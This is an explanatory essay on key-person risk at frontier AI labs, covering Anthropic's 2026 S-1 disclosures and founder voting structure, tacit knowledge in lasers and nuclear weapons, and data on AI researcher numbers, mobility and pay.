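# Key-person risk in frontier AI: what happens when a researcher's knowledge is lost to a lab or reaches a rival

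## What is key-person risk, and what could a rival want from an AI researcher?

Key-person risk is the risk that losing one or a few people will badly harm an organisation. In AI, the term applies above all to frontier labs, the companies and state projects that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These labs depend on researchers and engineers who know how to train such models, and nobody has written down everything they know. When one of them leaves, the lab loses part of that knowledge, and a competitor that hires the person may gain it. A competitor or a government may also try to get the knowledge without hiring anyone. Extraction means getting knowledge out of a person by any means, from a job offer to coercion.

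Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, described several of these dangers in its Form S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It announced the filing on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The risk factors section, which tells investors what could go wrong, takes up 93 of the form's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One of the more mundane risks listed is that Anthropic may fail to retain key staff.

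According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also told investors that threats to its proprietary data could come from nation-states and from insiders with access to its systems. Someone might take a job at the company under a false identity to reach that data, and outsiders might press employees to share it. Security specialists use the term "insider risk" for the danger that someone with authorised access leaks, steals or sabotages, willingly or under pressure.

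None of this is much evidence of how likely such events are. Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. CBS News describes the staff-related risks as things that could happen and mentions no case in which they did.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* says Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, mainly to add financial figures. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), which carries a CBS report, calls it the first frontier lab to go public. Investors had just been reminded of the effect a single departure can have. According to the same report, they were rattled by Jensen Huang's sudden exit from the chipmaker Nvidia a week earlier.

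### Control can depend on named people too

Anthropic also tied control of the company to seven people. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but no right to any money. The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose initial members are the chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and five other co-founders. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

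The share has no expiry date and ends only if enough founders leave. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At the same time, the company redeems its Class E shares, which give other employees a vote on a narrow set of issues. Five of the seven founders would therefore have to leave before the 90-day count started, and founder control would last another 540 days, or about a year and a half, after the fifth departure.

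After that, the share of the general vote held by ordinary Class A shareholders would rise from 49.9% to 100%. They still would not choose most of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

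So the arrangement can survive the loss of any four founders. But control could then rest with two people, since two of the three remaining founders, with one vote each, would form a majority. Anthropic chose this dependence on its founders fairly late. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts and found that the first confidential one had no founder share and left control with the trust. Anthropic's justification is that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The company, which the seven run, is in effect saying that they are hard to replace.

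Several of the people with the votes also have technical knowledge that a rival would want. According to another *Anthropic IPO* article from Financial Express, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Sam McCandlish is chief architect, Tom Brown is chief compute officer, and Christopher Olah leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Each founder keeps around 240 million shares after the offering, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so a rival would struggle to tempt one of them with pay alone.

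An employee can, however, have valuable knowledge without holding any of the founders' votes. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder, but Protos notes that he is not a member of Founder LLC. If he left, the founders' voting power would not change, whatever knowledge he took with him. The same is true of nearly all of Anthropic's employees, who numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to thezvi's reading of the S-1.

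### What a researcher knows

A researcher's knowledge comes in several kinds, and some pass to a rival far more easily than others. The examples that follow are invented.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method, which can be stated in words or code, that makes a model cheaper to train or more capable. For example, a team might find a change to the training procedure that produces an equally good model with a third less computing. An engineer could explain the change at a whiteboard in an afternoon, and the listeners could then test it themselves. Such a method may legally count as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

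The training recipe is much bigger, the full set of choices behind a model: the mix of data, the architecture (the design of the network), the settings, the order of the training stages and the fixes for failures. One item might be the share of computer code in the training data and when to raise it during training. These items depend on one another, so a share of code that suits one architecture may do harm in another. A rival that learned a few items would still have to work out the rest. Many people contribute to a recipe, so a person who spent two years on the data may know little about the settings.

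A rival could also want to know which experiments failed. A lab might spend two months on a training-data filter that improves small models but makes large ones worse. A researcher who saw this happen and then joined a rival could save it those two months with one remark. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the rival would only be skipping an experiment.

Research taste is skill at judging, before the results are known, which experiments are worth running. Given twenty proposals and enough computing power for two, a researcher with good taste is more likely than her colleagues to pick ones that work. She may not be able to explain how she does it. Taste is therefore a form of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person hasn't written down or can't write down fully. A rival cannot get much of it from a document or an interrogation, so it has to put the researcher to work.

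The roadmap is the lab's plan for what to train, when to train it, and which ideas to pursue. For example, a lab might have dropped its work on video and reserved its largest cluster of chips for a training run in the spring. Anyone who has heard this can pass it on in a sentence, but by the summer it is of little use.

Finally, an experienced employee knows who knows what. When a training run goes wrong, she remembers which colleague dealt with the same fault last year and calls him. This knowledge loses much of its value when she leaves, because her new employer does not have that colleague. Economists call the part of a person's productivity that exists only with particular colleagues "team-specific capital". But a rival's recruiters could still use her knowledge to decide whom to approach next.

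A lab can limit how much any one person knows through compartmentalisation, which means giving employees only the information they need for their own work. This works best for roadmaps and algorithmic secrets. It does nothing about research taste, which people keep when they leave.

### Who loses and who gains

Whether a rival gets any of this depends on what happens to the researcher. The table separates three events that people often treat as one when they talk about a lab "losing" its knowledge.

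| What happens | What the lab loses | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| The person leaves and joins nobody | The person's skill, judgement and unwritten know-how | Nothing directly |
| The person joins a rival | The same | The person's skill and future work, and any of the old lab's secrets that the person passes on |
| The person stays, but somebody copies the knowledge | Secrecy; the person goes on working as before | Whatever the person can state or hand over, and none of the future work |

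The events differ in their effect on the lab's lead, which is the number of months by which it is ahead of another developer in capability. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a rival, losing a certain researcher would slow it by one month, and her knowledge would save the rival one month. If she retires, the lead falls to five months. If she joins the rival, it falls to four, because the lab slows down and the rival speeds up. If she stays and somebody copies her knowledge for the rival, the lead also falls to five months, but the lab may not find out. These figures are arbitrary, and the loss and the gain may differ in practice. For example, a researcher with excellent taste but few secrets would slow her lab a great deal by retiring, but a spy would learn little from her.

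Moves between rival labs are well documented. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, and he now leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). When a firm gains technical knowledge by recruiting people from other firms, economists call it learning by hiring.

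Anthropic's origin shows that one kind of departure can turn into another. Its founders quit OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times, and Observer dates the new company to February 2021. They did not join an existing competitor when they resigned, but within months they had formed one. A lab that sees somebody leave for a sabbatical or a university post therefore cannot be sure which row of the table applies. Some governments prevent the move with an exit ban, which forbids a person to leave the country.

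Going public may make it easier for employees to leave, since they can start to sell their shares. Most existing holders of Anthropic stock must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to 365, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These limits don't require anyone to stay at the company.

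The S-1's warnings about pressure and false identities belong to the third event, because the employees whose knowledge is taken stay in their jobs, whether they give in to pressure or work alongside an impostor. The S-1 presents both as risks, not as incidents that have happened.

### How this differs from stealing a model

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them gets the model but not the skill to build the next one, though that skill may matter less as models do more of the research themselves. Anthropic has made weights a main focus of its security work and introduced a standard meant to keep outsiders from stealing them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In a June 2026 policy framework, it proposed that the law count the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026).

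A model's weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. A thief with suitable chips could run the model immediately, without understanding how the lab made it. But the stolen copy falls behind as the lab develops better models. The file is also large, and moving it over a network or on a device gives the lab a chance to notice the theft.

A researcher's knowledge has nearly the opposite properties. It is incomplete, and a rival needs chips, data, colleagues and months of work to turn it into a model. But good judgement and a sound grasp of method help with the next model and the one after that. Researchers carry this knowledge in their heads, so network monitors can't detect it leaving. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights or the person through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

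Measures that protect weights may therefore do little to protect what people know, and even protections for weights have left out the insiders who are hardest to stop. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. In that version, Anthropic promised to protect weights from theft by most attackers, including its own employees, but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The excluded insiders closely resemble the employees under outside pressure whom Anthropic described to investors in 2026. Such an employee could be useful to a foreign government without ever accessing the weights.

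## How much of a lab's know-how exists only in people's heads?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and wrote about science there in the mid-twentieth century. He is best known for writing that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), Polanyi had a political reason to care about the idea. He feared that governments would take control of science, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done. If the knowledge that mattered was personal, no state could possess it, and governments would have to leave research to researchers. On this view, a government that seized every document in a laboratory would still lack part of what the staff knew.

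In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride one can't explain how they do it, and children learn by watching and by trial and error rather than from a list of instructions.

Much of what a lab has failed to write down could easily be written down. An engineer may know which of two data files is the corrected one, and could say so in an email if anybody asked. A lab can reduce its dependence on her by having her keep better notes, but notes won't help with a skill that she can't put into words, like riding a bicycle. So it matters how much of a technical expert's knowledge can be written down.

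### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this question in laboratories that were trying to copy each other's work. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure gives a gas laser more power, but electricity tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly, as the laser requires. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, solved the problem by sending very short electrical pulses across the tube instead of along it. Origin had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970.

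The laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

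Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was by then a considerable literature, including preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged people with it. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody moved for a longer period, such as a fellowship or a student placement. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

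Authors had left some things out on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove a result but too little for readers to repeat it. Most of the British universities saw one another as competitors, and scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more.

In other cases the researchers didn't realise what mattered. Collins gave an example many years later in a *Physics Today* Q&A. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not how far apart they should be. A builder who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would make a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

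Written instructions could also overstate the precision required. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be made very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. But another laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

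These two causes of failure have different consequences for a lab that fears losing its knowledge. A researcher who has kept something back can reveal it in conversation with a new employer or an interrogator, but pressure won't make her reveal something she doesn't know is important. She may still recognise it when she sees somebody else's equipment. A scientist at Origin told Collins that only previous experience had let him see why another laboratory's laser worked. It worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought hardly mattered.

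Collins called the laser case untypical of science as a whole. The field was new and experimental, so few scientists had picked up the necessary skills in their training. He didn't rule out somebody building the laser from publications or reinventing it. An American university laboratory was trying to follow a later article that gave scale drawings and even part numbers, although its first step was to phone the authors. Eight of the twelve transfers needed only visits and telephone calls, so much of the knowledge missing from the articles could pass between experts quite quickly once they were in contact.

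Contact between Russian and Western physicists was harder, and the delay there was much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examined measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. Russian scientists made the measurements about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat them, in the summer of 1999. Collins attributed at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

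### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

A skill that exists only in people can be lost when they die. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be "uninvented" this way. Explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols, survives in libraries and computer files. But weapons designers also rely on judgement that they acquire by designing and testing weapons. If all design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody with that judgement would be left. A later government could still build a bomb, but its scientists would have to reinvent much of the work even if they had the old diagrams.

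Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The basic physics was already known when it opened in 1943, and some physicists expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. According to MacKenzie, whose book reprints the article, the technical staff had reached around 3,000 less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but the two sociologists wrote in The Independent that many of the staff were doing engineering work the physicists had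 underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers' "judgement" is largely a sense of what a seemingly minor change to a design will do. Dennis, who summarises this research and related work, reports that the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people at that level. The designers had computer simulations of nuclear explosions, but were often happy if a test result came within 25% of the prediction.

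The spread of nuclear weapons seems to count against the idea that tacit knowledge is essential to building them. By the mid-1990s, five countries besides the United States had exploded nuclear devices, and three more had, or had once had, the ability to make them, despite efforts to stop experts from moving between programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the later programmes had to reinvent much of the technology. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to reproduce an American design, with help from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and both had trouble. According to Dennis, the Soviet programme took four years, slightly longer than the original American project.

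That comparison is weaker than it seems. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in those four years, and a shortage of plutonium would have delayed it however skilled its bomb designers were. Another of Dennis's cases has a similar problem. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, but they were trying new designs and materials, so the failures don't show that they would have been unable to copy an existing design.

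Pakistan's bomb program is closer to a clean test. In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two. This removed much of the industrial problem, but Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's work because its scientists still had to learn how to build the device. He warns that the story rests on news reports.

MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence suggestive, not conclusive. They concede that a country that starts late already knows that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make, and that it can draw on skills from nuclear power stations and conventional weapons. They also concede that there may be a simpler way to make a crude bomb. Dennis makes a more modest claim than uninvention. He concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer,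 but that a determined state will probably succeed in the end.

Equipment can also replace some of the skill that people hold. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine and train people to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubted that this had happened with nuclear weapons. They argued that Iraq's programme showed that a country still needed tacit knowledge even when it could buy advanced equipment.

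The United States has since come closer to the situation they described. In 1995 it began a programme to maintain its weapons indefinitely without testing them. Linton Brooks, then head of the agency responsible for the weapons, said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment. Gusterson (2005) describes design teams that feared even a new epoxy glue might stop an ageing weapon from working. These teams had the files, the computers and the weapons, but they were unsure because they could no longer test a whole device.

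To make nuclear disarmament irreversible, a country would have to lose more than tacit knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of that knowledge alongside the break-up of the materials, skills and institutions that support a weapons programme. Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole rather than to individuals, according to a review by Keith Taber of Cambridge University. The team-specific capital that a researcher leaves behind when she changes employers may be a small-scale example of this shared knowledge.

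### Is training a model like building a laser?

A frontier lab probably has tacit knowledge, such as how to recognize early signs of trouble in a training run. Training a large model can take weeks or months, and the run may become unstable. Engineers watch the loss, a number that measures the model's errors and should gradually fall. If it suddenly jumps, the team could wait for it to recover, or go back to a saved copy of the model, skip some of the data and continue with smaller adjustments at each step. The log will record what they did, but it may not record that one engineer had distrusted a much smaller wobble two days earlier, or what made her suspicious.

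Records of data choices also leave out the reasons for them. A file can show that 12% of the training text comes from a certain source, but not that the team chose 12% after a quick look at some bad outputs and never tried 8%. People who debug training runs also learn where to look first. When a model performs worse than expected, an experienced engineer might check how the software splits text into pieces before she changes the training method, because the splitting caused the problem the last three times. She could write this down, but she probably has more urgent work.

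Failed experiments are easy to describe, but labs have little reason to publish them and busy researchers little reason to write them up. Similarly, the laser builders Collins studied kept details to themselves that they could have described.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 when he was at OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that labs "grow" models more than they build them, and that training them "is not straightforward". He was explaining why models are hard to control, though, and didn't say how much of the process his staff had written down.

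A serious counterargument is that an AI lab's apparatus consists largely of software. A computer needs a value for every setting before it can run a program, whereas the laser builder's diagram could leave out the distance between a capacitor and an electrode. Any setting that affected the model is therefore probably in the code or in the configuration files, which list the settings for each run. Labs can also log the loss at every step and save copies of the model during training. An engineer thus has a far better record of a departed colleague's work than anyone had of how a physicist filed an electrode.

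Such a record helps most when a lab repeats what it has already done. But a lab usually wants its next model to be bigger or different, which will make some of the old settings wrong. The files show which values the team used last time but may not show which ones to change. Livermore's designers were in much the same position, with complete documents for the old weapons and plans for new ones.

Some of a lab's most valuable secrets may be very short. In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry's algorithmic secrets include "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the council's transcript. He added that people were surely trying to steal such secrets and might be succeeding.

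Amodei named no such secret and didn't explain the figure. He was also asking the US government to help protect companies like his, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The figure is still plausible. At the same event he spoke of models that cost $1 billion to train, and a method that cut the cost of one such run by a tenth would save $100 million. A few lines of code could describe such a method. Finding them might have taken a large team a year of mostly failed experiments, which would explain how something so short could be worth so much.

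If Amodei is right, part of the danger comes from knowledge that doesn't exist only in experts' heads. The secrets he describes are short and explicit, so a competent rival could test one immediately after hearing it. The lab that discovered the method would lose no ability if the person who knew it best resigned, because it would still have the code.

The spread of methods between AI developers also suggests that outsiders can often rebuild what they haven't been taught. Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He also said that OpenAI was first with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and that Anthropic had since made its own innovations in that area. As with the bomb, a developer that knows something is possible can search for it with more confidence. But we can't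 tell from these cases how much came from independent work and how much from publications, recruits or leaks. The rebuilding was also expensive. By Amodei's account, DeepSeek spent only a few million dollars on training its model but billions on the surrounding research and development.

A direct test would be to give a skilled outside team a lab's code, logs and data, forbid contact with the people who made the model, and ask the team to train an equally good model and then a larger one. If the team matched the original but struggled with the larger model, the missing knowledge would lie mostly in judgement about what to change. No frontier lab is known to have published such a test, which would be expensive and would require the lab to hand over secrets it wants to protect. Estimates of how much of a frontier lab's know-how is tacit must therefore rely on inference from older technologies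 and from how the work is done.

### What can pass in an hour, and what takes months

The kinds of knowledge described earlier can still be sorted by how a rival would have to get them. The table does this by rough judgement, not measurement.

| What it takes | Knowledge that passes this way | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's conversation | A short algorithmic secret, the result of a failed experiment, the main points of the roadmap | Check that it is true and make it work with its own models |
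| Documents, code or data | Most of the training recipe, including exact settings, the data mix and the order of stages | Work out the reasons behind the choices and adapt them to its own chips and the next model |
| Months of work beside the person | Research taste, a feel for when a run is going wrong, habits of debugging | Supply good colleagues and enough computing power for the person to use the skill |

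When a researcher resigns, the lab keeps its code and its short secrets, and mostly loses her judgement. A rival that only questions her gains mostly the short secrets. The recipe is safer than its value would suggest, because nobody can remember thousands of settings, and taking the files is much riskier for her than talking. A rival that hires her can also get her judgement, but that takes time.

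Collins noticed that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise. The time an AI developer needs to learn another lab's methods should also depend partly on what its own staff already know. Engineers who have trained large models would know which questions to ask, and might learn from a few conversations what would take a newcomer months.

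## How few people does frontier AI depend on?

A lab can lose one researcher without much harm if thousands of others have the same skills, but several people in the industry have claimed that very few people have them. In early 2025, a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade wrote in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that an accomplished technologist had once told him "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He didn't name the technologist or explain the basis for the number, so the estimate is hearsay. He added that the number had since grown, but that very few people could extend the frontier. A low number supports his essay's argument that AI researchers have more power than people think.

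In a May 2025 Reuters report carried by Gulf Times, eight unnamed sources put the number of elite researchers at anywhere from "a few dozen to around a thousand". Many in the industry believed these researchers had contributed far more than their colleagues to the development of large language models. Reuters gave no method for the estimates. The highest is more than ten times the lowest, which suggests that the sources had different groups in mind.

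Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a much larger number in August 2025. He told CNBC that OpenAI could probably find "many thousands" of people able to discover the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that the world had tens or hundreds of thousands (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He said companies were paying so much for researchers because they hoped a "medium-sized handful of people" could find those ideas. Rivals were trying to hire his staff at the time, so he had a reason to say that the supply of such people was large.

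Altman and the unnamed technologist may not disagree. The technologist was counting people who already knew how to make a leading model, while Altman was counting people able to do research at that level, many of whom have never worked at a frontier lab. A lab that loses an experienced researcher in the middle of a training run needs somebody from the smaller group, unless it has a year to train a replacement from the larger one.

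Labs recruit from outside the field. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI talent, told Reuters that Anthropic had hired theoretical physicists and that other AI companies had hired people from quantum computing. When The Pragmatic Engineer ranked the companies Anthropic hires from, the payments company Stripe came third, after Google and Meta. That ranking probably includes many ordinary software engineers, so it is weak evidence about who can learn to train a frontier model.

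### How many people work at the labs?

Zeki Data used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The count included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical employees. Zeki may have missed people who don't appear in public sources, but many of those it counted probably work on products or smaller models. A group of 100 would be about 0.5% of the total, and a group of 1,000 about 5%.

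A lab's headcount is a poor guide to how many researchers it has. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses employment data, found that human resources, recruiting, finance and legal staff together made up 16.6% of employees across six AI labs. If Anthropic matched that average, about 880 of its 5,300 employees would work in those departments, not counting sales or marketing staff.

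Even if the technologist's figure of 100 was right at the time, it is probably too low now, because the labs are much larger than when the Brookings essay appeared. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so at least four in five of its current staff joined later. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI.

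Perhaps nobody knows how to make a whole frontier model, since each person usually works on only part of the training recipe. The Economist found 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. Such a project could need hundreds of people and still depend heavily on a few of them. For example, if only one engineer understands how the team prepares its data, her departure could cause serious trouble. A lab would therefore learn more from counting the people who could take over a particular person's work than from estimating how many people frontier AI depends on worldwide.

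### Where do top researchers work?

Studies that compare countries define "top" much more broadly. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, uses researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference. It calls them roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because the conference accepts between a fifth and a quarter of the papers it receives, but that is a share of papers, not of researchers. A student who helped with one accepted paper counts as much as the person who designed a lab's best model, and a researcher whose employer keeps her work secret may not count at all.

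MacroPolo also collected career data on a smaller group, which it treated as the top 2%. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, this group was all 955 people who wrote the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation at the 2022 conference. Far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country. Even this group is larger than most of the estimates Reuters heard.

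The table shows where authors in the broader group worked. The 2019 and 2022 figures are MacroPolo's, as cited in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The Economist applied the same method to the 2025 conference.

| NeurIPS year | Sample | Working at US institutions | Working at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 authors of 175 papers | 59% | 11% |
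| 2022 | 867 authors of 186 papers | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 papers | 32% | 37% |

MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its samples. The Economist's sample was larger, but China's five-point lead in 2025 could still be partly chance. The change since 2019 is far too large to be chance. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that a Chinese university, Tsinghua, also ranked first among authors' institutions in a count of every accepted paper in 2025, with Google second.

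This doesn't mean that China has more people who can train a frontier model. The Economist warns that Chinese academics may need conference papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. A lab that publishes less will seem to have fewer top researchers even if nobody leaves.

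In the same studies, authors with a first degree from a Chinese university made up 29% of the sample in 2019, 47% in 2022 and about half in 2025. The share with an American first degree fell from 20% in 2019 to 12% in 2025. Among authors at American institutions in 2025, about 35% had a Chinese first degree, and about as many had an American one. Only 15% of GPT-5's listed contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though that list includes non-technical staff. American labs that vet foreign-born employees more strictly would therefore be screening a significant part of their workforce.

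Most of the Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Only 41 of the 87 worked for companies and another 40 were professors, so "top researcher" in these studies is a loose proxy for someone a frontier lab depends on.

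One of the ten who moved to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. He counts as one departure out of 100, although he has probably done more for Chinese AI than most of the others could have. But Chinese labs don't always need people with foreign training. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that surprised DeepSeek's rivals in January 2025, had a degree from outside China.

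### How often do researchers change labs?

Researchers often move between labs, which makes it harder for each lab to keep its methods to itself. Zeki found that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least three in five joined a direct competitor. Each such move can add to the number of people who know how more than one lab works, which makes it less likely that only 100 people have the necessary knowledge.

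Researchers sometimes follow colleagues to a new lab. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon did the same. In the same week Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that a prominent recruit can help attract others, so an employer may be paying partly for the people who will come later.

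The best-known retention figures are fairly old. SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures are weak evidence about the hiring contest that followed. They also cover employees in general, not just researchers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention is hard to assess at companies as young and small as Anthropic and OpenAI then were.

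Zeki's newer figures give the number of technical staff who join a lab for each one who leaves. Anthropic gained 22 people for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. But the ratio depends on hiring as well as retention. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year. If one hires 20 and the other 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, though both kept 90% of their staff.

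### What can pay tell us?

Pay of tens of millions of dollars for one researcher is some evidence of scarcity, because companies probably wouldn't pay that much if they thought the person was easy to replace. But most of the pay figures come from anonymous sources or from people with an interest in the matter.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million a year. By comparison, top engineers at big technology companies earned an average of about $542,000 a year, including shares. Two sources said OpenAI had offered a few researchers $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to stop them from joining a startup. OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

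The most famous figure comes only from Altman, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. He was describing a competitor's offers to people he wanted to keep. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* that Meta's packages were worth up to $300 million over four years. Ma mentions a report of one offer above $1 billion, but gives no name or source for it. Offers can also overstate what was paid, because a person may refuse one or leave before collecting all of it.

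Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI, a chatbot startup, according to Axios. That price covered the whole group, so it doesn't show what Google would have paid for Shazeer alone. Axios reported his later move to OpenAI but not his pay.

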